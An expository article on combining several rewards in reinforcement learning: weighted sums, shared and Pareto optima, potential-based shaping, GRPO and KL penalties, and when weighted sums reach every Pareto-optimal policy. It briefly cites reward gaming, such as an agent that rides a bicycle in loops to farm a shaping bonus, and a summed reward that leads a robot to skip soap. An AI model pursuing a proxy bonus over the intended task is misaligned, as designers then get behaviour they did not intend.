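# Adding rewards together in reinforcement learning, and when the result is a joint optimum

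## What does it mean to add rewards together, and what would a joint optimum be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Most standard algorithms need exactly one number at each step, but designers usually have several goals. For example, a traffic light should keep queues short and pedestrians safe, and a language model should give a correct, brief answer in the required format. A common solution is to give each goal its own reward, multiply each reward by a fixed weight, and train the agent on the sum. The behaviour that earns the highest total may or may not be the best joint solution, depending on how "best" is defined when there are several goals.

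### One reward, then several

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), a doctoral thesis on learning with several objectives, uses a traffic light as its running example. The state is the number of cars waiting on each road, the action is which direction gets the green light, and the reward is minus the total queue length.

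The return is the sum of the rewards an agent receives over time, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In Röpke's example, ten cars wait north–south and four wait east–west. At each step, a green light clears its whole queue, and then one new car joins each queue. A policy that always gives green to the longer queue produces total queues of 14, 6, and then 3 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $-14 - 0.9 \times 6 - 0.81 \times 30 = -43.7$, where 30 is the discounted sum of the repeating threes. When outcomes are random, researchers use the expected return, which they call the value of the policy.

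*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the longer text. A reward model or a verifier (a program that checks the answer) scores the finished response. Since every response ends, the paper sets the discount factor to 1.

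With several objectives, the reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ as a vector $\mathbf{V}^\pi$ of expected returns, one per objective. Unlike numbers, vectors cannot always be ranked. One policy may be better on the first objective and worse on the second, and the decision process does not determine which is preferable.

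A weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, ranks policies by assigning each objective a weight $w_i$ and comparing $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi = w_1 V_1^\pi + w_2 V_2^\pi + \dots$ By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, but only their ratios matter, so multiplying them all by ten gives the same ranking. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price (rescaled so the weights add up to 1), and the weighted sum is what the haul is worth.

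### The value of the sum is the sum of the values

In practice the designer adds the rewards first, at every step, and trains on the total. The ranking above adds the values afterwards. The two procedures agree, because expectation is linear:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} \gamma^k (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big].$$

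Here $\mathbf{r}_{k+1}$ is the vector of rewards that follows step $k$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the quantities are correlated, so the identity does not require the objectives to be independent. The identity turns a problem with many rewards into an ordinary problem with one, which standard algorithms can handle. As in other single-reward problems, if the agent observes the full state, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state.

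The formula implicitly assumes that every objective uses the same discount factor. Suppose the designer discounts safety at 0.99 per step and delay at 0.9. The weight of safety relative to delay then grows by a factor of 1.1 with each step, reaching about 2.6 times its initial value after ten steps. No fixed set of weights on the per-step rewards can reproduce this change. The problem does not arise for language models that use a discount factor of 1 for every objective.

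The identity holds for each policy separately, so the policy with the highest total may not have the highest value on each part.

### One response with several rewards, or several prompts with one reward each

Two different practices go by the name of summing rewards in language-model training. In one, several rewards score the same response. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the company MiniMax, has an example from training on agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps and calls tools such as a search engine. The reward at step $t$ is

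$$r_t = \alpha \, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}.$$

The process term penalises mixed languages and malformed tool calls, and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning. The speed term compares the time the run took with a reference time. The last term measures performance on the task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the other two terms relative to it.

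*OmniSapiens* (2026) describes a model trained to interpret social behaviour. Its reward is 0.8 times the task reward, plus 0.2 times a reward for the right format, plus 0.75 times a penalty term for overlong responses. On a classification task, before any length penalty, a right answer in the wrong format earns 0.8 and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) also adds rewards for correctness, format and length, but its length reward peaks at a target length and falls off on both sides, so a very short answer earns no extra reward for being short.

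The other practice gives different prompts different rewards and mixes the prompts in one batch. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes training a model specialised in reasoning on batches of 256 prompts, of which 90% were science questions, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. Another language model judged the science and mathematics answers, and the code was checked with test cases, so no answer to a science question received a coding reward. NVIDIA trained an earlier model in the same line, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on 21 environments at once, each a set of prompts paired with a reward.

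At first sight nobody is adding anything here. The addition happens in the average over prompts. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, write the quantity that mixed training maximises as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{d} \alpha_d \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D}_d,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)}\big[R_d(p, y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $d$ runs over the domains, $p$ is a prompt from domain $d$, $y$ is the model's response and $R_d$ is that domain's verifier. The weight $\alpha_d$ is the share of prompts that come from domain $d$. So this too is a weighted sum, with the average score in each domain as the objectives and the sampling shares as the weights. Read this way, NVIDIA's 90/5/5 batch counts a one-point gain in science as much as an eighteen-point gain in mathematics.

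Probably no one holds that preference. Engineers also choose shares for other reasons, such as how much a skill still has to improve or how long its answers take to check. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA blended 55% multiple-choice questions, 30% tool calling and 15% structured output in one stage, partly because the three kinds of response take similar time to generate and verify, which keeps the hardware busy. The shares still weight the rewards, whatever the reason for choosing them.

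Both practices often occur in the same training run. MiniMax mixes prompts from four domains (reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general questions) and raises the share of coding and agent prompts in later stages. The reward for its agent tasks is therefore a sum within a larger sum over domains, and the weights in the larger sum change during training.

The distinction matters because rewards conflict for different reasons in the two cases. When several rewards score the same response, the task itself may force a trade-off. For example, a proof that spells out every step is longer than one that doesn't, so rewards for detail and brevity can conflict. When each prompt has its own reward, the model can usually identify the kind of task from the prompt, and a good chemistry answer to one prompt doesn't prevent a good program in reply to another. If the two skills interfere, it is because they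 share parameters.

Rewards can also be combined by multiplying them. While training a model to answer questions about videos, NVIDIA multiplied the reward for a correct response by a factor that falls from 1.0 to 0.95 as the reasoning grows from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. A wrong answer gains nothing from being short, as it could if the rewards were added. The product is still a single reward that an algorithm can maximise, but its expected value is not a weighted sum of expected correctness and expected brevity.

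### How training uses the total

Training a language model on a reward means adjusting the parameters $\theta$ so that the expected reward rises. Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction of that adjustment from samples. The model writes some responses, and the method raises the probability of each token in proportion to the reward of the response it belongs to. Shen and colleagues derive the rule from the expected reward alone:

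$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a sampled run with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The environment's own probabilities drop out of the derivation because they do not depend on $\theta$.

The rule is noisy when it uses raw rewards. If every reward is positive, it makes good and bad responses alike more likely and relies on many samples to sort them out. Subtracting a baseline that depends on the state but not on the action reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than was typical. If Röpke's traffic light had first given green to the shorter queue and then followed its policy, the return would have been −49.1 instead of −43.7. The advantage of that choice is −5.4, so training would make it less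 likely.

Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores each with a reward $R_i$, and compares them with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response out of four is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same, there is nothing to compare and the prompt teaches the model nothing. Every token of a response receives that response's advantage, and token $t$ of response $i$ contributes

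$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The clipping removes any incentive to move that ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. With $C_i$ for the average contribution of the tokens in response $i$, GRPO maximises

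$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_G}{G}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

When several rewards score one response, $R_i$ is their weighted sum. When the batch mixes domains, each prompt's group has its own verifier, mean and standard deviation, and the algorithm adds rewards across domains only when it averages over the batch, as Yu and colleagues describe. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ rescales each group's rewards, so training may not balance them in the proportions the weights specify.

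The last term in the formula is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Because the penalty is another term in the sum, even a run with a single reward and a positive $\beta$ trades two things off, and its best policy is generally not the one that earns the most reward. Unlike an ordinary reward, the penalty depends on the policy as well as the response. Some teams leave it out, and NVIDIA set its coefficient to zero in the mixed stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*.

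### Three things "joint optimum" can mean

A shared optimum is a policy that is best on every objective at once, and it may not exist. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The results of these policies make up the Pareto front. The intended optimum is the policy that best fits the designer's true preferences over all the objectives, even if those preferences are unknown.

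Röpke compares four settings of a traffic light by average delay and by a safety score from 0 to 10. The table adds the preference of a designer, such as a city that wants the safest setting with an average delay of at most nine minutes. It also adds the weighted sum, using Röpke's weights of 0.3 on minus the delay and 0.7 on safety.

| Policy | Delay (minutes) | Safety | Shared optimum? | Pareto-optimal? | Intended optimum? | Weighted sum |
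|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | no | yes | no | 3.3 |
| B | 8 | 7 | no | yes | no | 2.5 |
| C | 12 | 7 | no | no | no | 1.3 |
| D | 9 | 7.5 | no | yes | yes | 2.55 |

No policy is a joint optimum, because B has the shortest delay and A has the best safety score. Three of the four policies are Pareto-optimal. C is not, because B is just as safe and four minutes faster. The city wants D, but A has the best weighted sum, even though it violates the city's limit.

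A policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that beat it on one objective and matched it on the rest would have a higher total. This guarantee is weak here, since three of the four policies are Pareto-optimal. Better weights would not help the city either. A has the highest total when delay gets less than half the weight, and B does when delay gets more than half. As long as these four are the only policies available, D never has the highest total, because of the shape of the Pareto front.

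The intended optimum is the hardest of the three to pin down, because the preferences that define it may not be written down anywhere. In the mining example, they are written down as prices. If the owner cares only about revenue, those prices are the right weights and the weighted sum is exactly what the owner wants. Roijers and colleagues then consider an owner who prefers a site with some of each mineral, to keep different clients content, even though that site holds less in total and no set of prices would select it. They also describe a planner who must weigh a faster train line against the view it would spoil. The planner may find it much easier to choose between finished plans than to set a rate of exchange in advance. A weight of 0.2 on correct formatting is also a rate of exchange, but there is no market price to base it on.

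None of these difficulties would arise if the traffic light had a fifth setting with a delay of eight minutes and a safety score of 9. That setting would be best on both delay and safety, so the city would choose it. It would be the only Pareto-optimal policy of the five, and it would maximize every weighted sum with positive weights.

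## When is one policy best on every reward at once?

The fifth traffic-light setting had the highest total for any choice of positive weights, as any shared optimum would. If no shared optimum exists, a policy that maximises the sum scores below the best achievable value on at least one objective.

### The condition and its proof

The policy class is the set of policies that training can choose from, and $V_i^*$ is the highest value that any policy in the class reaches on objective $i$. A shared optimum is a policy in the class that reaches $V_i^*$ on every objective. If one exists and every weight is positive, the policies that maximise the weighted sum are exactly the shared optima.

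To prove this, take any policy $\pi$ and compare its total with the total of the separate bests:

$$\sum_i w_i V_i^* - \sum_i w_i V_i^\pi = \sum_i w_i \,(V_i^* - V_i^\pi).$$

No bracket on the right can be negative, because no policy exceeds the best value for any objective. A shared optimum makes every bracket zero, so no policy has a higher total. Any other policy with the same total also makes the right-hand side zero. Since the weights are positive and no bracket is negative, every bracket must then be zero, so that policy is also best on every objective.

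Turner (2022) proves one direction of this in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. If one policy does at least as well as another on each of two rewards, it also does at least as well on any combination of them with non-negative weights. So a policy that is optimal for both rewards is also optimal for any such combination. The other direction needs strictly positive weights. If the traffic light's designer gives safety a weight of zero, the fifth setting ties with setting B, which has the same delay but a worse safety score.

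When there is no shared optimum, every policy leaves at least one bracket above zero, so the best total is lower than the sum of the separate bests. This gap measures how much the objectives conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, which suggests a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. In the past she usually chose cheaper flights, which suggests −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The four flights score as follows.

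| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her past choices | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −100 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −70 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −80 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −100 |

The highest values of the two rewards add up to −36, but no flight has a total above −70. The five-hour flight has the highest total, though it is best on neither reward. The weights now matter too, because doubling the weight on Alice's words gives the two-hour flight the highest total.

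The weights matter again if no policy is best on every objective, even if one comes close. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and some policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best value on every objective. Its weighted shortfall is at most $\epsilon$, so the same is true of the policy that maximises the weighted sum. But that policy's whole shortfall may fall on one objective $j$, where it can be as large as $\epsilon / w_j$. NVIDIA's batch, for example, is 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% programming. If some model could come within one point of the best score in all three, a model that maximises the mixed score could still be as much as 20 points short in mathematics, but only about 1.1 points short in science.

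### Potential-based shaping: a reward that cannot conflict

Designers often add a bonus because the task reward comes too rarely to learn from. If the bonus is poorly designed, the agent can learn to pursue it instead of the task. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal instead rode in a loop and kept collecting the bonus.

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of bonus never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

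$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard proof. Over a run of $T$ steps, the potential that each step adds is subtracted again at the next step, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

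If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the bonus adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return, whatever the agent does.

Suppose state A has potential 2, state B has potential 5, the goal has potential 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 2.5, and going from A to B to the goal earns a discounted total of $2.5 - 4.5 = -2$. Going back to A once on the way earns $2.5 - 2.88 + 2.025 - 3.645 = -2$, so repeating the move from A to B doesn't increase the total.

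Shaping meets the shared-optimum condition because all policies have the same value on the bonus $F$. Every policy is therefore optimal for the bonus, so the policies that are optimal for the task are shared optima of both. The weight on the bonus doesn't matter either, since multiplying $F$ by a constant is the same as multiplying the potential by that constant.

The potential doesn't even have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property to use guidance from a model whose estimates of how close a state is to the goal may be wrong. A bad potential can still slow learning. Bahrpeyma explains that, for simple learners that keep a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero, so a good potential works like a good first guess. With neural networks, Müller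 and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory it should make no difference.

The 1999 theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any bonus that lacks the potential form, there is some environment and some task reward for which every policy that is optimal with the bonus added is suboptimal for the task. Bahrpeyma cautions that other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments, though only the potential form is safe in all of them. A bonus for correct formatting, for example, does no harm at any weight if some policy gives the best possible answers and always formats them correctly.

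That formatting bonus is not potential-based shaping, however. A finished response is a final state, so its potential must be zero, and the shaping rewards must add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt. A bonus that gives a higher reward to one finished response than to another can't do this. The rewards for format and length in language-model training are therefore separate objectives, and whether they share an optimum with correctness depends on the task.

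### When different prompts do not compete

Shared optima also arise when each prompt has its own reward, as in training on a mixture of science, mathematics and programming. In the formula that Yu and colleagues use for mixed training, prompt $p$ contributes

$$\sum_d \alpha_d \,\mathcal{D}_d(p)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p)}\big[R_d(p, y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_d(p)$ is the probability of drawing that prompt from domain $d$. The quantity that training maximises is the sum of these contributions over all prompts.

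Now suppose the policy class is unrestricted, so that how the policy answers one prompt doesn't limit how it can answer another. The best policy can then maximise each prompt's contribution separately. If each prompt also occurs in only one domain, and so reveals its task, its contribution has only one term. The factor $\alpha_d \mathcal{D}_d(p)$ in that term is positive and the same for every response, so the best response is the one with the highest score under $R_d$. A policy that gives the best response to each prompt is best in every domain at once, whatever the sampling shares. The argument also covers agents that take many steps, as long as the text so far includes the original prompt, because runs that start from different prompts then never reach the same state.

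In the ideal case, where one policy is best on every reward, the exchange rate implied by NVIDIA's 90/5/5 batch (one point of science for eighteen of mathematics) doesn't change which policy is best, because giving up points in one subject would not gain any in the other.

The split fails when a prompt doesn't specify which task it belongs to. For example, the request "Sort 3, 1, 2" might be equally common within a programming domain, where the tests require a program, and a general domain, where the judge requires the sorted list. If neither grader accepts a response that contains both, the model can satisfy only one, and the answer for the domain with the larger sampling share has the higher expected reward. Naming the task at the top of the prompt would restore the split.

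### Shared parameters and limited capacity

Training a real model can't adjust its answer to each prompt independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. In an extreme case, a model has only one adjustable number, the probability $u$ of reasoning at length, which applies to every prompt. If long reasoning earns the reward on competition problems and a quick reply earns it on trivia questions, the expected rewards are $u$ and $1-u$. No setting of $u$ is best on both, even though the prompts are easy to tell apart. A policy that reasoned at length only on competition problems would be best on both, but this model can't represent it.

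Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, work out how much capacity a network needs to avoid this. They study supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers instead of rewards. Their main model is a linear network with one layer of $q$ features shared by all $k$ tasks, and a separate output layer for each task. They assume that no task's best predictions are a weighted combination of the other tasks' best predictions. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can reach the best result on every task at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the features.

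The smallest case has two tasks and one feature. We can draw each task's best predictions as an arrow of length 1, with the two arrows at right angles. A feature at angle $\varphi$ to the first arrow captures a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ of the first task and $\sin^2\varphi$ of the second, and the two fractions add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is $0.4 + 0.2\cos^2\varphi$, which is highest when $\varphi = 0$, where the feature captures all of the first task and none of the second. A second feature would remove the conflict.

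Hu and colleagues extend the favourable case to a nonlinear network. With $n$ training examples and $k$ tasks, a shared layer of $nk$ units is enough to fit every task perfectly, because each task can have its own block of $n$ units. Such a layer is very wide, and fitting the training examples perfectly does not guarantee good answers to new ones. Still, the result suggests that conflict between tasks depends partly on model size.

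Enough capacity ensures that the policy class contains a shared optimum, but training may not reach it. The same parameters shape the answers to many prompts, so an update that improves one answer can worsen others, and a run can end with one skill worse than the network allows. How much this interference hurts language models in practice is an empirical question. Turner makes the related point that two rewards with the same optimal policies can lead training to different policies.

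### What a KL penalty changes

Only the reference model minimizes the KL penalty. One policy can therefore be best on both the task reward and the penalty only if the reference model is already best at the task, in which case there is no reason to train it.

Consider a single prompt whose reward $R$ has weight $w$. Training maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

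Define a new policy that raises the probability of well-rewarded responses,

$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{wR(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\tilde\pi$ and positive otherwise, so $\tilde\pi$ is the only optimum. How far it moves from the reference model depends on the ratio $w/\beta$.

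Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. With a weight of 1, the best policy is correct about 65% of the time. With a weight of 0.2, it is correct about 27% of the time. The lower weight causes this drop without any competition from other tasks, since each prompt still has its own solution. It makes the reward smaller relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the best policy moves less. With a much smaller penalty, the weight makes almost no difference. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a weight of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 485 million.

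This result applies to weights that multiply the reward, not to sampling shares. When a domain supplies more of the prompts, its rewards and its KL penalties both count for more in the average, and the ratio between them stays the same. In the ideal case of unrestricted policies, a 90/5/5 batch therefore has the same optimum as an even one, with or without the penalty. In GRPO, if a prompt has only one reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any multiplier on that reward, so the multiplier doesn't change the balance with the penalty as the formula predicts.

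### When each reward is partly wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the rewards correctly describe what the designer wants. If they don't, the best policy for their sum can miss the intended optimum in a way that the best policy for either reward alone would not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent starts in one state and must move to one of three others, where it stays. Each state has three features. One reward gives credit only for feature 1, the other only for feature 2, and neither for feature 3.

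The table gives illustrative numbers for the example. Suppose a household robot can wash dishes in three ways. Feature 1 is speed, feature 2 is water saved, and feature 3 is whether the robot uses soap.

| Method | Speed | Water saved | Soap | Sum of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wash | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful wash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick rinse | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

The reward for speed leads to the fast wash, and the reward for saving water leads to the careful wash. Both washes use soap, but the sum of the two rewards leads to the quick rinse, which uses no soap.

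Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that if the same behaviour is best for two rewards, it is also best for every weighted average of them. That result does not apply here, because the two rewards have different best policies that only share a feature. The shared feature is not guaranteed to appear in the best policy for a weighted average.

If only speed and water matter, the quick rinse is a good compromise and is Pareto-optimal. But designers often adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves well. A designer who tested each reward separately would have seen the agent use soap both times and had no reason to reward it. If soap is worth 2 points, either kind of wash is worth 3 in total and the quick rinse is worth 1.6, so adding the rewards produces a worse result than using either one alone. The separate tests would not have revealed this problem, because neither reward on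 its own leads to the rinse.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that combines behaviours instead of adding rewards. It simulates runs of two agents, each following one of the rewards, and then infers a reward that would explain the mixture of runs. Repeating this with different proportions of runs from each agent gives a range of plausible rewards. An agent that follows any of these rewards has average features between those of the two original agents, so it preserves any feature on which they agree, such as soap. Its true return is also never lower than the worse original agent's.

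The range of rewards also preserves the disagreement between the sources, which a sum discards. In a small simulated kitchen, one reward favoured toast and a weaker one favoured cake. The agent was supposed to make dough, which both need, and then wait until it knew more. With the sum, it always made toast. With the proposed method, it was much more likely to stop at the dough, though it sometimes did nothing. Caution has a drawback in the dishwashing example too, because an agent that stays between the two kinds of wash will never choose the quick rinse, even when the owner cares only about speed and water.

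## Can a weighted sum reach every Pareto-optimal policy?

If no policy is best on every objective, the designer has to choose a compromise. The usual method is to change the weights, train again and see whether the new balance is better. With positive weights, this search always ends at a Pareto-optimal policy, but it can reach the compromise the designer wants only if some set of weights gives that compromise the highest total.

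Researchers disagree about whether a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that sums with fixed weights "provably" miss parts of some Pareto fronts. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that adjust to a user's preferences, also reports that weighted sums perform worse on such fronts than one nonlinear alternative. But Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that when training fails to find Pareto-optimal policies, the weighted sum is not the cause.

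The answer depends on the policy class. If the agent can randomise freely, a weighted sum can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, although training may still have trouble finding them. It can miss some if the agent must act deterministically or its network is too small.

### A mine with three sites

Suppose a mining company can send its truck to one of three sites. Each trip yields 10 kilos of copper at the northern site, 10 kilos of zinc at the southern site, or 4 kilos of each at the middle site. The three deterministic policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another means getting less of one mineral.

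If copper has a weight of $w$ and zinc a weight of $1-w$, the totals are $10w$ for the north, $10(1-w)$ for the south and 4 for the middle. Since $w$ and $1-w$ can't both be below 0.5, one of the outer sites always has a total of at least 5, so the middle site never has the highest total. If the middle site yielded 6 kilos of each mineral instead, it would have the highest total for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

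A graph with copper on the horizontal axis and zinc on the vertical axis shows the difference. For any fixed weights, all points with the same total lie on a straight line. Raising the total moves the line up and to the right, and changing the weights tilts it. The best policy is the last point the line touches as the total rises. With weights of 0.5 each, the line passes (4, 4) at a total of 4 and reaches both (10, 0) and (0, 10) at a total of 5. With any other weights, it touches one of the outer points last. A point at (6, 6) would lie beyond the segment that joins the outer points, so the line would touch it last for some weights.

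A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, which here is a triangle with corners at the three scores. A supporting line touches a set and has the whole set on one side. Maximizing a weighted sum finds the points where a supporting line touches the upper right of the hull, so it misses (4, 4), which is at the lower left. Every boundary point of a convex set has a supporting line, so if the set of results is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum.

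If the company tosses a fair coin before each trip to decide whether to send the truck north or south, the expected yield is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both minerals. The middle site is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so the weighted sum no longer has to reach it.

The coin toss is Pareto-optimal, but no weights make it the only optimum. Its total is 5 for every $w$. One of the outer sites has a higher total unless $w$ is exactly 0.5, where the coin toss ties with both.

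The traffic light example has the same structure. Setting D, which the city wanted, has an average delay of nine minutes and a safety score of 7.5. Tossing a coin each day to choose between A and B gives the same average delay but a higher average safety score of 8.

Randomising isn't always acceptable. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy that leaves part of a medical treatment decision to chance would be hard to explain to practitioners. Choosing a site by coin toss also never yields both minerals on the same trip. A company that needs some of each on every trip would prefer the middle site, even though its averages are lower.

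### Why free randomisation leaves no gaps

Tossing a coin once at the start to choose which of two policies to follow always gives the average of their values, but the agent has to remember the result of the toss. Most algorithms look for stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone, perhaps at random. Stationary policies can achieve these averages too, but this is less obvious because averaging the action probabilities of two policies doesn't generally average their values.

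Suppose the truck makes two decisions, first whether to go north or south and then whether to dig at the site it reaches. The northern policy drives north and digs there, but would not dig if it were in the south. The southern policy does the reverse. If we average their action probabilities in every state, the truck drives north half the time and digs on only half of those visits. The same happens in the south, so the truck collects an average of 2.5 kilos of each mineral instead of 5.

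The remedy is to average how often the two policies take each action. The occupancy measure of a policy, which Grand-Clément calls its state-action frequencies, records the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The value on objective $i$ is then a plain sum over states and actions,

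$$V_i^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \mu^\pi(s,a)\, r_i(s,a).$$

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since the truck can only dig in the north as often as it arrives there. If $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$ and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$, then

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a).$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$, and the right side counts starts and arrivals there. Every table of non-negative numbers that satisfies these equations belongs to some stationary policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

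$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

In states that the agent never visits, it can do anything.

The equations are linear, so the average of two valid tables is another valid table. It belongs to a stationary policy whose value is the average of the original two values. The set of achievable values is therefore convex. For the truck, the averaged table has 0.5 visits to the northern site and 0.5 digs there, so the resulting policy digs with probability $0.5/0.5 = 1$. It does the same in the south and yields (5, 5). The valid tables form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains.

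Lu, Herman and Yu prove this convexity for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Their Proposition 3 states that the achievable values of stationary policies form a convex set, whether the agent starts in a fixed state or a random one. They write that researchers had believed for over a decade that these sets were irregular. One of their two proofs uses occupancy measures, which Kallenberg had shown in 1983 to form a convex set.

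The other proof changes a policy in several states at once. The running example has two states with two actions each. The actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. After any action, the agent is equally likely to be in either state next, and the discount factor is 0.5. Starting from the first state, a policy's value is 1.5 times its expected reward in that state plus 0.5 times its expected reward in the second.

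An agent that picks its actions by coin toss scores (8.25, 5.25). Changing the odds in only one state improves one objective at the expense of the other. But if the agent takes the first action 60% of the time in the first state and always in the second, it scores (8.9, 5.6), which is better on both. Lu, Herman and Yu show that combined changes like this can move a policy's value in any direction, unless the policy is optimal for some weighting of the objectives. Such changes can therefore move the value along the segment between two achievable values without leaving the achievable set.

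Proposition 4 states that any policy with the highest weighted total under positive weights is Pareto-optimal. Because of this convexity, the proposition also gives a converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted total for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

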